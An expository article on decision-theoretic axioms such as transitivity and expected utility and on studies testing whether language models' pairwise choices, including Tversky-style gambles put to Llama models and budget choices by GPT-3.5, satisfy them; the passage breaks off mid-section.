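# Testing whether AI systems' stated preferences satisfy transitivity and other axioms of rational choice

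## What the axioms of rational choice say and what follows from them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices fit together. Its axioms of rational choice are conditions on preferences. One is that an agent can compare any two options, and another is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Economists and philosophers developed these axioms with people in mind, but researchers have recently applied them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe many pairs of options to a model, ask it to choose one from each pair, and check whether its choices fit the axioms.

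A model's stated preference is what it says it prefers when the answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the model's choices when they have consequences inside a task, such as spending a budget. In both cases, "prefers" refers to a pattern in the model's output, whether or not anything like wanting lies behind it.

The axioms are worth testing because if preferences over a finite list of options satisfy two of them, completeness and transitivity, a utility function can represent those preferences. A utility function gives each option a number, with the higher number always going to the preferred option. For 500 options, it would condense 124,750 pairwise comparisons into 500 numbers.

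Economists once largely took "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure that explained people's preferences. In 1909, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough for this, and economists came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a numerical description of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces this history. A researcher who fits a utility function to a model's answers is using the later sense of the word, and so is not claiming that the model enjoys anything.

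### Preferences, gaps and cycles

It is convenient to start from a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. For any two options A and B there are then four possibilities:

- A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. The agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B.
- B ≽ A but not A ≽ B. The agent strictly prefers B.
- A ≽ B and B ≽ A. The agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B.
- Neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A. The agent has a preferential gap.

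Completeness rules out the last case by requiring that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for any two options. Its plausibility as a requirement of rationality depends on the options and on what "preference" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between making two more people literate and having two more people reach the age of sixty. Someone who has no view on that pair does not seem irrational. Many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgments a person holds but does not require her to have a judgment about everything. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, still require that the missing preferences could be filled in without violating any other axiom.

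If preference just means choice, however, completeness holds automatically whenever the agent has to choose, because it always picks some option. A language model instructed to reply only with "A" or "B" has to choose, so any gap in its preferences will not show up as a missing answer.

Transitivity is the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. It implies that strict preference and indifference are also transitive, and it rules out cycles of strict preference such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Acyclicity, the absence of such cycles, is a weaker requirement. In a standard example, a drinker is offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. She cannot taste a single grain, so she is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but she prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is therefore intransitive, although her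 strict preferences contain no cycle.

Strict cycles can also arise from reasons that look sensible one at a time. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences takes from George Schumm, an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and she is indifferent about the rest. She likewise prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one, which completes the cycle. Within each colour, her indifference is not transitive, as with the coffee drinker. For example, she is indifferent between the second and third red balls and between the third and first, but prefers the first to the second.

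Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Larry Temkin has argued that if speed matters most when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C, the three preferences need not be transitive. John Broome replies that a fully described option cannot become more or less desirable merely because of what it is compared with. If the comparison does change something about the option, the description should include that change, and the apparent violation disappears. This reply creates a problem for experimenters, because someone with enough freedom to redescribe the options can explain away any violation. Donald Davidson thought that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is part of the meaning of "longer than". The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades by which a dealer can repeatedly take money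 from an agent with cyclic preferences.

### From an order to numbers

The result about utility functions has a short proof for finite lists. Each option gets a score equal to the number of options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. For example, given four outcomes of the kind researchers put to language models, a model might prefer a horse to a kayak, be indifferent between a kayak and a pet parrot, and prefer either of these to $10.

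| Option | Options it is at least as good as | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | horse, kayak, parrot, $10 | 4 |
| Kayak | kayak, parrot, $10 | 3 |
| Parrot | kayak, parrot, $10 | 3 |
| $10 | $10 | 1 |

The scores reproduce all six comparisons. In general, A ≽ B exactly when A's score is at least as high as B's. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score cannot be lower than B's. If A ≽ B fails, completeness gives B ≽ A, and by the same reasoning B's tally includes everything in A's. It also includes B itself, which A's tally lacks, so B scores strictly higher.

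Conversely, preferences that match a set of numbers must be complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. A cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself. The counting method fails on this cycle because each option beats one other and ties with itself, so all three score 2, and the equal scores don't reflect the strict preferences.

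Only the order of the scores is meaningful. The scores 100, 7, 7 and −2 would describe the four outcomes above just as well as 4, 3, 3 and 1, so we can't infer from them how much better the horse is than the kayak.

Under weaker axioms, numbers can still represent preferences, but less fully. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that an agent who cannot compare some options can still have a utility function that gives A a higher number than B whenever she prefers A to B. A higher number no longer implies a preference, however. Many different rankings will fit her preferences, and the whole set of rankings can be used to represent them. If only acyclicity holds, the options on a finite list can still be given numbers so that the agent prefers A to B exactly when A's number exceeds B's by more than some threshold, which may differ from pair to pair. Acyclicity is a weak restriction, and the coffee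 drinker's preferences satisfy it.

### What lotteries add

Knowing how someone ranks outcomes is enough to choose between outcomes that are certain, but not always enough to choose under risk, because utilities that give the same ranking can favor different choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most prefers to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. If these outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

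In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how preferences between lotteries can fix the missing distances. The lottery pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise. They assumed completeness and transitivity and added two axioms, which *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) states as follows.

**Continuity.** If L₁ ≽ L₂ ≽ L₃, there is a probability p such that L₂ ∼ pL₁ + (1−p)L₃. Some mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one.

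**Independence.** For every lottery L₃ and every probability p with 0 < p ≤ 1, L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if pL₁ + (1−p)L₃ ≽ pL₂ + (1−p)L₃. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change which one the agent prefers. An agent who prefers a horse to a kayak should also prefer an even chance of a horse or $10 to an even chance of a kayak or $10.

The theorem is that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. (It assumes that the agent has preferences over every mixture of the lotteries in question, and that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries counts as the simple lottery with the same overall chances.)

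In outline, the proof assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, every other outcome x is as good as some lottery between those two, and u(x) is defined as that lottery's chance of the best outcome. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its equivalent mixture makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The result is a lottery between only the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best outcome equals the original lottery's expected utility. A higher chance of the best outcome makes such a lottery better, so the original lotteries rank by expected utility.

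Suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. The destinations come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375, so she should prefer it to a one-third chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, which has an expected utility of 1/3.

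These utilities are unique up to scale and zero point. Multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, gives utilities that represent the same preferences. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be at 4. On either scale, the difference in utility between Bangkok and Amsterdam is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff, so comparisons of utility differences are now meaningful.

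Both new axioms have critics. Continuity seems to require accepting some tiny chance of death for a gain of $10. Many people deny that they would, although they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death. The Allais paradox is a famous counterexample to independence, a pair of choices in which many people violate the axiom without seeming foolish. Asking a language model about guaranteed outcomes can at most establish a preference order. Testing whether it maximises expected utility also requires questions about lotteries.

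### Telling a gap from indifference

An indifferent agent and an agent with a gap look the same on a single question, since neither has a preference between A and B. The small-improvement test distinguishes them by slightly improving one option, from A to A⁺, and then asking about A⁺ and B.

If an agent is indifferent between A and B, it must prefer A⁺, a slightly improved version of A, to B. From A⁺ ≽ A and A ≽ B, transitivity gives A⁺ ≽ B. If B ≽ A⁺ also held, then A ≽ B ≽ A⁺ would give A ≽ A⁺, which contradicts the assumption that A⁺ is better. So A⁺ ≻ B. An agent who still has no preference after the improvement was therefore not indifferent to begin with. In the usual kind of illustration, which goes back to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, someone cannot rank a military career against the priesthood and still cannot after the army offers a slightly higher salary.

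Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, allows that the attitude may be turbulent, a "tortured ambivalence". The opaque sweetening puzzle also comes from Hare, and *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops from it an impossibility result for decision theories that allow such attitudes. In the puzzle, a coin toss has decided which of two options is in which of two closed boxes, and one box also contains a dollar. Every utility function that fits the agent's preferences gives the box with the dollar a higher expected utility, which is a reason to take it. Yet the agent also knows that, whichever way the coin fell, she does not prefer what is in that box to what is in the other. If she were simply indifferent between the two options, this conflict could not arise, because she would prefer the contents of the box with the dollar either way.

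The test assumes transitivity. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone who assumes completeness instead can use the same answers to argue against transitivity. If every pair without a preference counts as a tie, then A ∼ B and B ∼ A⁺ while A⁺ ≻ A, which violates transitivity. The answers alone show only that the two axioms cannot both hold. Interpreting the pattern as a gap in the preferences means keeping transitivity and giving up completeness, which needs a further reason.

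A gap can also be explained in several ways. The agent may have a definite ranking that she has not worked out, it may be vague which option she prefers, or the options may not be comparable. Ruth Chang argues that options can stand in a further relation, parity, in which they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. The small-improvement test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The first may apply to a language model, since reasoning for longer before answering might reveal a ranking that a quick reply does not.

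### How researchers obtain a model's preferences

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world to a model, labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the letter as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders and, for most experiments, asked each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 1.0 the model draws them according to its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. An option's choice probability is the share of replies that favour it.

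Researchers who have access to a model's token probabilities can calculate how often it would choose each option without sampling repeatedly. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so they can take the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the start of the reply and divide each by their sum. When the reply is a single letter, repeated samples at temperature 1.0 converge on the same figures. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of each letter depends on that reasoning, so a measurement from one reply doesn't give the overall probability.

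Models are sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, and the most troublesome is the order of the options. Let q₁ be the chance that a model picks option x when x comes first, and q₂ the chance when x comes second. The average over both orders is (q₁ + q₂)/2. For a model that always picks the first option, this is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for every pair. A model that is indifferent and picks at random also gets 0.5, so the average is the same for an indifferent model and one that ignores the question.

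Averaging over the two orders still helps when a model favours both one option and one position. If position raises a choice probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in one order and lowers it to 0.5 in the other, the average is still 0.7. The correction fails near 0 and 1, because a probability can't move past those limits. If the true probability is 0.9 and the shift is 0.3, the two orders give 1 and 0.6, and the average drops to 0.8.

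Mazeika and colleagues interpret always choosing the first option as a model's way of expressing indifference when the format allows no other. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o replied "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both. They also found that utility models predicted held-out answers better after averaging over the two orders. The example is good evidence that the model responds to the content of the options and that position decides only when they are close. It does not establish indifference, because a model with a preferential gap between a car and middling sums of money would behave in the same way, and the three amounts are too far apart to distinguish the two explanations. The small-improvement test would do so by comparing the car with $3,100. The better predictions do not establish indifference either,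 since averaging would also help if the position effect were an artefact that overwhelmed weak preferences.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) presented every pair of options to each model in both orders and in four wordings. They also replaced fixed labels with random identifiers, so that a preference for the letter A could not be mistaken for a preference for an option. With 50 items there are 1,225 pairs, so this design requires 9,800 prompts per model before any repetition.

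The order of presentation can make a model's answers transitive even when they depend only on position. Suppose a researcher keeps the options in a fixed list and always presents the earlier one first. A model that always picks the first option presented will then choose the earlier item in every pair, and its answers will form a perfectly transitive ranking identical to the researcher's list. If the researcher instead randomizes the order for each pair and asks about each pair once, the same model's answers will be random.

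### How often chance produces a cycle

A model that answers by coin flip will, on average, produce a cycle in one triple of options out of four and look transitive in the rest. Three options make three pairs, and if each pair has one winner, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. Two of them are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), and the other six are the six possible rankings.

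For k options there are k(k−1)/2 pairs and k! possible rankings, so random answers form a complete ranking with probability k!/2^(k(k−1)/2).

| Options | Pairs | Chance of a complete ranking | Expected number of cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% | 5 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.24% | 8.75 |

A complete ranking of four options is thus weak evidence of consistent preferences, while one of seven would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Random choices produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, however long the list is, so the share of cyclic triples is the natural measure for large sets.

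The cycle rate expected by chance depends on how the researcher treats ties. With ten coin-flip answers per pair, 24.6% of pairs split five to five. If the researcher counts those pairs as indifference, a strict cycle needs three untied pairs, and its probability falls from 25% to about 10.7%. A reported cycle rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher handled ties.

A rate of cycles far below chance shows that something orders the options, but it does not identify what. Any rule that scores each option separately and picks the higher score would never produce a cycle, even if the score were just the length of the option's description. A cycle also does not prove that there is no order, because a model with a firm ranking and a little randomness in its replies will produce some cycles among options that are close together in that ranking. Testing transitivity on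 real answers therefore requires a theory of noisy choice, which psychologists developed by offering people gambles.

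## Tversky's gambles, put to people and to Llama models

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles, A to E, that he expected to lead some people to form cyclic preferences. Each gamble pays a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing. The prize falls and the chance of winning rises from A to E.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
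| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose someone treats two chances of winning as equal unless they differ by more than 3/24. She chooses the gamble with the larger prize when the chances count as equal, and the one with the better chance otherwise. She then prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, each time for the extra 25 cents. But E's chance of winning is 4/24 higher than A's, so she prefers E to A, and her preferences form a cycle.

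Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. It can be sensible when one of the measurements is imprecise. For example, an employer who cares most about intelligence might pick the more experienced of two candidates with similar IQ scores, because the tests are not perfectly reliable.

Tversky printed each prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, to encourage people to use the rule. Sectors of 7/24 and 8/24 look much alike, and people could not calculate exact expected values from the cards.

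Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who mostly took the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but chose E over A. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between every pair, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. At the end of a session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money, so these were revealed preferences.

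The majority choices of six of the eight subjects formed a cycle. Subject 1, for example, chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but A over E only 15%. Another subject said in an interview that he chose by the prize when the gambles were close and by the probability when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, the subject answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

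Because of the screening, we can't estimate from these results how common such cycles are. Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce them reliably at all. How often they appeared also depended on the chances and prizes in the gambles. When he gave a version of the preliminary test to 36 other students, 13 showed the cyclic pattern with the gambles above, six when he spread the chances further apart, and eight when he moved the prizes closer together.

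### Transitivity when answers vary

Subject 1 chose B over A in five of his 20 answers, so it is not clear that he prefers A to B in the sense the transitivity axiom requires. The axiom applies to preferences that either hold or don't, but people and language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Almost any chooser with some randomness would fail if a single stray answer counted as a violation, and no chooser would fail if researchers could dismiss any answer as a slip. Researchers therefore replace the axiom with conditions on choice probabilities, three of which are common. In these conditions, P(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B, and P(BA) = 1 − P(AB).

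Tversky used **weak stochastic transitivity**, which requires that if P(AB) ≥ 1/2 and P(BC) ≥ 1/2, then P(AC) ≥ 1/2. It holds exactly when some utility function gives A at least as high a number as B if and only if the chooser picks A over B at least half the time.

**Strong stochastic transitivity** requires that, under the same conditions, P(AC) is at least as large as both P(AB) and P(BC). Choices meet this requirement if each option has a fixed score and the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option grows with the gap in scores, because the gap between A and C is then the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

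**Mixture of rankings.** The chooser draws each answer from one of several transitive rankings, and P(AB) is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. For any three options, this implies

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose each comparison counts as 1 if a ranking satisfies it and 0 if not. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so it contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 to the left-hand side. Any other ranking satisfies at most one of the first two comparisons, so it contributes at most 1. The average over all the rankings therefore can't exceed 1. With up to five options, choice probabilities fit some mixture of rankings whenever the inequality holds for every choice of A, B and C. Larger sets need further conditions.

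Two examples show how these versions come apart.

| P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | passes | fails | fails (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2) |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | fails | passes (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1) |

In the first row, the majority choices form the ranking ABC, so the weak condition holds. The strong condition fails because P(AC) is 0.6, which is less than 0.9. A mixture of rankings can't produce these choices either. At most 10% of the answers can come from rankings that put B above A, and at most 10% from rankings that put C above B. At least 80% must therefore come from the ranking ABC, so P(AC) would have to be at least 0.8.

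The second row comes from equal shares of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate it with a professor who meets a student three times a week at the alumni center (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She always picks whichever is closer to the room where she has just taught. Her Monday classroom gives the ranking ABC, her Wednesday classroom BCA and her Friday classroom CAB. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although her ranking is transitive every day. Majority preferences among three voters can form the same cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

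So a chooser can satisfy either weak stochastic transitivity or the mixture of rankings without satisfying the other. Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter, and for up to five options it implies both.

### Reanalysing the cycles

If a person's rankings can change between answers, a cycle in her majority choices doesn't prove that she ever had cyclic preferences. Subject 1's answers, for example, fit this explanation well if we suppose that he drew each answer from one of five equally likely rankings: ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD.

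| Pairs | His choices of the gamble with the larger prize | The equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% | 80% |
| A–C, B–D, C–E | 70%, 65%, 60% | 60% |
| A–D, B–E | 45%, 40% | 40% |
| A–E | 15% | 20% |

Every figure is within ten percentage points of the mixture's, and with only 20 answers per pair, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the mixture of rankings on the choices of all eight of Tversky's subjects. Six had choice proportions that no mixture could produce exactly, but only one subject's departure from the model was statistically significant, and another's was borderline (p = 0.05). They also point to a neglected 1985 correction by Iverson and Falmagne, who showed that Tversky had compared his test statistics with the wrong reference distribution. With the right one, only one of the violations of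 weak stochastic transitivity was significant. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson supported Tversky's conclusion, but it did not include mixtures of rankings among the explanations it compared.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran an experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened. They updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars and added two more sets of five gambles. In one set, the gambles all had the same expected value. In the other, the prizes were gift certificates for things like sandwiches and coffee. Each student again made 20 choices for every pair. The choices departed significantly from a mixture in two of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, both involving the same student. At the 5% level, one would expect up to two or three such results by chance.

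In simulations, the test rejected the mixture for 76.6% of choosers whose probabilities lay outside it. But the researchers picked those choosers at random, and Subject 1's results suggest that a noisy version of Tversky's rule may be harder to detect.

The experiment also shows that counting cycles alone can mislead. The researchers divided each student's answers into 20 rounds of ten pairs, which contain 200 triples of gambles. The two combinations with significant violations had 29 and 46 cyclic triples, but 12 combinations without a significant violation had more than 29. Coin flips would produce about 50, and several students came close. Someone who flips coins would also fit the mixture perfectly, because equal shares of all possible rankings give every pair a probability of one half, so passing the mixture test doesn't show that someone has lasting preferences.

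The mixture's good fit does not establish that people choose this way. Subject 1 would need to hold rankings such as CDEAB, which doesn't order the gambles by prize, chance of winning or expected value. Tversky's rule gives a reason for the cycle, and one of his subjects described using it. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same data, but they prefer the simpler transitive account. They also object to forced choices, which hide indifference and preferential gaps. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) still describes human violations as rare and debated.

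### The same gambles put to ten Llama models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, put gambles of this kind to ten language models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Meta released these models in 2023 and 2024, so the results don't describe current systems. The Llama 2 models had 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the Llama 3 models had 8 or 70 billion. At each size, the researchers tested a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a version that Meta had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions, called "chat" in Llama 2 and "instruct" in Llama 3.

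The experiment used Tversky's three gamble sets and two from a 2014 study by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, with prizes between about $16 and $32. Each question came in six formats, which combined two ways of writing the chance of winning (a fraction or a percentage) with three ways of writing the prize (a bare number, a number followed by "dollars", or a number with a dollar sign). Each set had five gambles, which make 20 ordered pairs, so the five sets in six formats gave 600 questions. Each of the ten models answered every question ten times with different random seeds (numbers that determine the random draws when a model picks a word), giving 60,000 answers. No money depended on the answers, so they were stated preferences.

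The researchers combined the answers from the two orders in which each pair appeared, which gave them 20 answers per pair, as many as Tversky had from each subject. For every combination of model, gamble set and format, they calculated one Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity and one for the mixture of rankings, 600 in all.

A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed answers under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Song and colleagues compared transitivity with an unconstrained model that allows any choice probabilities, including cyclic ones. The unconstrained model's best fit is always at least as good as the transitive model's, but the Bayes factor averages over all the probabilities a model allows, so the unconstrained model loses support for the many that fit badly. A value of 1 favors neither side. The researchers counted values above 3.16 (the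 square root of ten) as substantial evidence for transitivity, values below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors counted against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the only model to fail both tests on the same questions. Six of the 11 came from the format with dollar signs and percentages, although it contained the same information as the others. With so few violations, most of them from one model, we can't tell whether this format is a problem for language models generally or mainly for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

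Song and colleagues conclude that the models largely satisfied transitivity, and suggest that the extra training of the chat and instruct versions may have made their answers more variable. The first conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Only 11 of the 600 results were violations, but some of the other 589 were inconclusive, and a model can get a favorable result without having a ranking of the gambles.

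When the presentation orders are pooled, a model that always answers "Gamble 1" appears indifferent between the gambles in every pair, because it chooses each one ten times out of 20. According to Song and colleagues, about 12% of all possible choice probabilities for five options satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and about 5% fit a mixture of rankings. If all choice probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the largest possible Bayes factors are the reciprocals of these shares, a little over 8 for weak stochastic transitivity and 20 for the mixture.

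If a model chose each gamble in every pair 10 times out of 20, the mixture would get a Bayes factor close to its maximum of 20, because probabilities near one half lie well inside the region it allows. Weak stochastic transitivity would get a Bayes factor of 1, because such answers don't show which gamble in each pair is more likely to be chosen. The model that always answers "Gamble 1" would thus count as substantial evidence for transitive preferences. A model that followed one ranking in all 20 answers to every pair would instead do better on the weak condition.

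The results for nine of the ten Llama models, all except Llama 3 70B Instruct, generally favored the mixture. These models may have switched between several rankings, or position or chance may have decided many of their answers, leaving the pooled choices close to even. The same ambiguity affects the comparison between base and further-trained models, because a base model that ignored the gambles would be very unlikely to fail the mixture test, and its lack of violations would not be evidence about its preferences. Reporting the two presentation orders separately would help distinguish these cases. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, did this with moral vignettes and found that averaging the two orders could create transitivity that was missing from the separate results.

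There may also be fewer independent answers than it seems. The appendix lists one of the ten seeds twice, and asking the same question with the same seed should give the same answer.

### One-token answers and familiar gambles

Song and colleagues limited each reply to a single token because some base models had produced unusable text. Llama 3 8B, for instance, had written that it chose the first gamble, then the second, then neither. The new prompt ended with "I choose Gamble", so the model only had to add a number. This made every answer easy to score, but it also hid such confusion and kept the models from comparing expected values in writing before they answered. The results therefore concern the models' immediate answers, and the researchers acknowledge that reasoning first can make answers more accurate on problems that have a correct solution.

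The gambles may have been familiar to the models. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years, and Meta trained the Llama models on publicly available text, which could well include the gambles and discussions of people's choices. A model might then repeat a published pattern, or recognise a textbook problem and favor the gamble with the higher expected value. There is little sign that the models reproduced the famous cycle. Tversky's original set, which had produced the most cyclic patterns among his students, accounted for only one of the 11 violations. Four came from one of the 2014 sets, in which the gamble with the larger prize also has the higher expected value. Because the models may have seen these gambles before, the low number of violations is weak evidence about how they would choose between unfamiliar ones.

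The Llama models also read the chances as exact figures, such as "7/24" or "29.17%", whereas Tversky had made them hard to compare by showing his subjects sectors of a disc. Exact figures give a chooser less reason to treat neighbouring gambles as equally likely to win. The experiment therefore tested the models on Tversky's numbers without fully recreating the conditions that had led his subjects to choose in cycles.

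The same researchers later got a much less favorable result with the same gambles. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested 20 open-weight models, including newer ones from Alibaba, Google and Mistral, and reported "substantial and systematic transitivity violations in many models". They read the choice probabilities directly from the first token of the reply instead of estimating them from samples, so they could detect violations too small to show up in 20 answers. They also added stricter conditions requiring a model to keep its choice probabilities above 0.75 or 0.9, so part of the increase in violations may come from a more demanding test.

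The new study also varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, which can change whether a model fits a mixture of rankings. For a choice between two tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces the odds of each choice with their square root. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 (odds of 9, 9 and 1.5) become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55 (odds of 3, 3 and about 1.22). The sum in the mixture inequality falls from 1.2 to 0.95, so the same model now satisfies the inequality on the same questions. Its result on weak stochastic transitivity stays the same, because changing the temperature never moves a probability across one half. This holds for each presentation order separately, but an average of the two orders can cross one half when the temperature changes.

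## GPT models spending a budget

When a shopper with a budget buys one bundle of goods, she passes up every other bundle she could have afforded, so her purchase gives a researcher many more comparisons than the single one from a choice between two gambles. Economists use such purchases to test whether a utility function fits a buyer's choices, without asking her what she prefers.

Suppose a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more. Her purchase directly reveals that x is at least as good for her as y. If y would have cost less and she always wants more, the preference is strict, because she could have bought y and had money left for something extra. These comparisons can form chains, as when x is revealed to be at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain leads from x to z, no purchase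 directly reveals a strict preference for z over x.

For example, a buyer might choose four units of one good and one of another, written (4,1), when their prices are 2 and 1, and (1,4) when the prices are 1 and 2.

| Prices | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 9 | 6 | (4,1) |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 9 | (1,4) |

Each time, she spends 9 when the other bundle would have cost 6. Her purchases therefore reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which violates GARP.

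Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a utility function can account for a finite set of purchases exactly when they satisfy a consistency condition, which Hal Varian restated as GARP in 1982. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p, and let the buyer choose x₁ at prices p₁, x₂ at p₂ and so on. GARP holds if and only if there are numbers u₁, u₂, … and positive numbers λ₁, λ₂, … such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

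uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle she bought at purchase t, and λₜ is what an extra unit of money was worth to her then. In the example, the difference in cost is 6 − 9 = −3 both times, so u₂ would have to be at most u₁ − 3λ₁, and u₁ at most u₂ − 3λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

When the numbers exist, they define a utility function for all bundles. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) across the purchases. If she could have afforded x at purchase t, the term in brackets is zero or negative, so the utility of x can't exceed uₜ.

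GARP either holds or fails, so researchers usually add Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly the purchases violate it. They treat the chosen bundle as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent, and the index is the largest e at which the violations disappear. In the example it is 6/9, or about 0.67. An index of 0.95 means a utility function fits the purchases if we ignore missed savings of up to 5%.

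### GPT-3.5 and 100 points

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time. They told it to act as "a human decision maker" and divide 100 points between two commodities, with exchange rates written as "1 point = X units". Each simulated subject did this 25 times at randomly generated prices.

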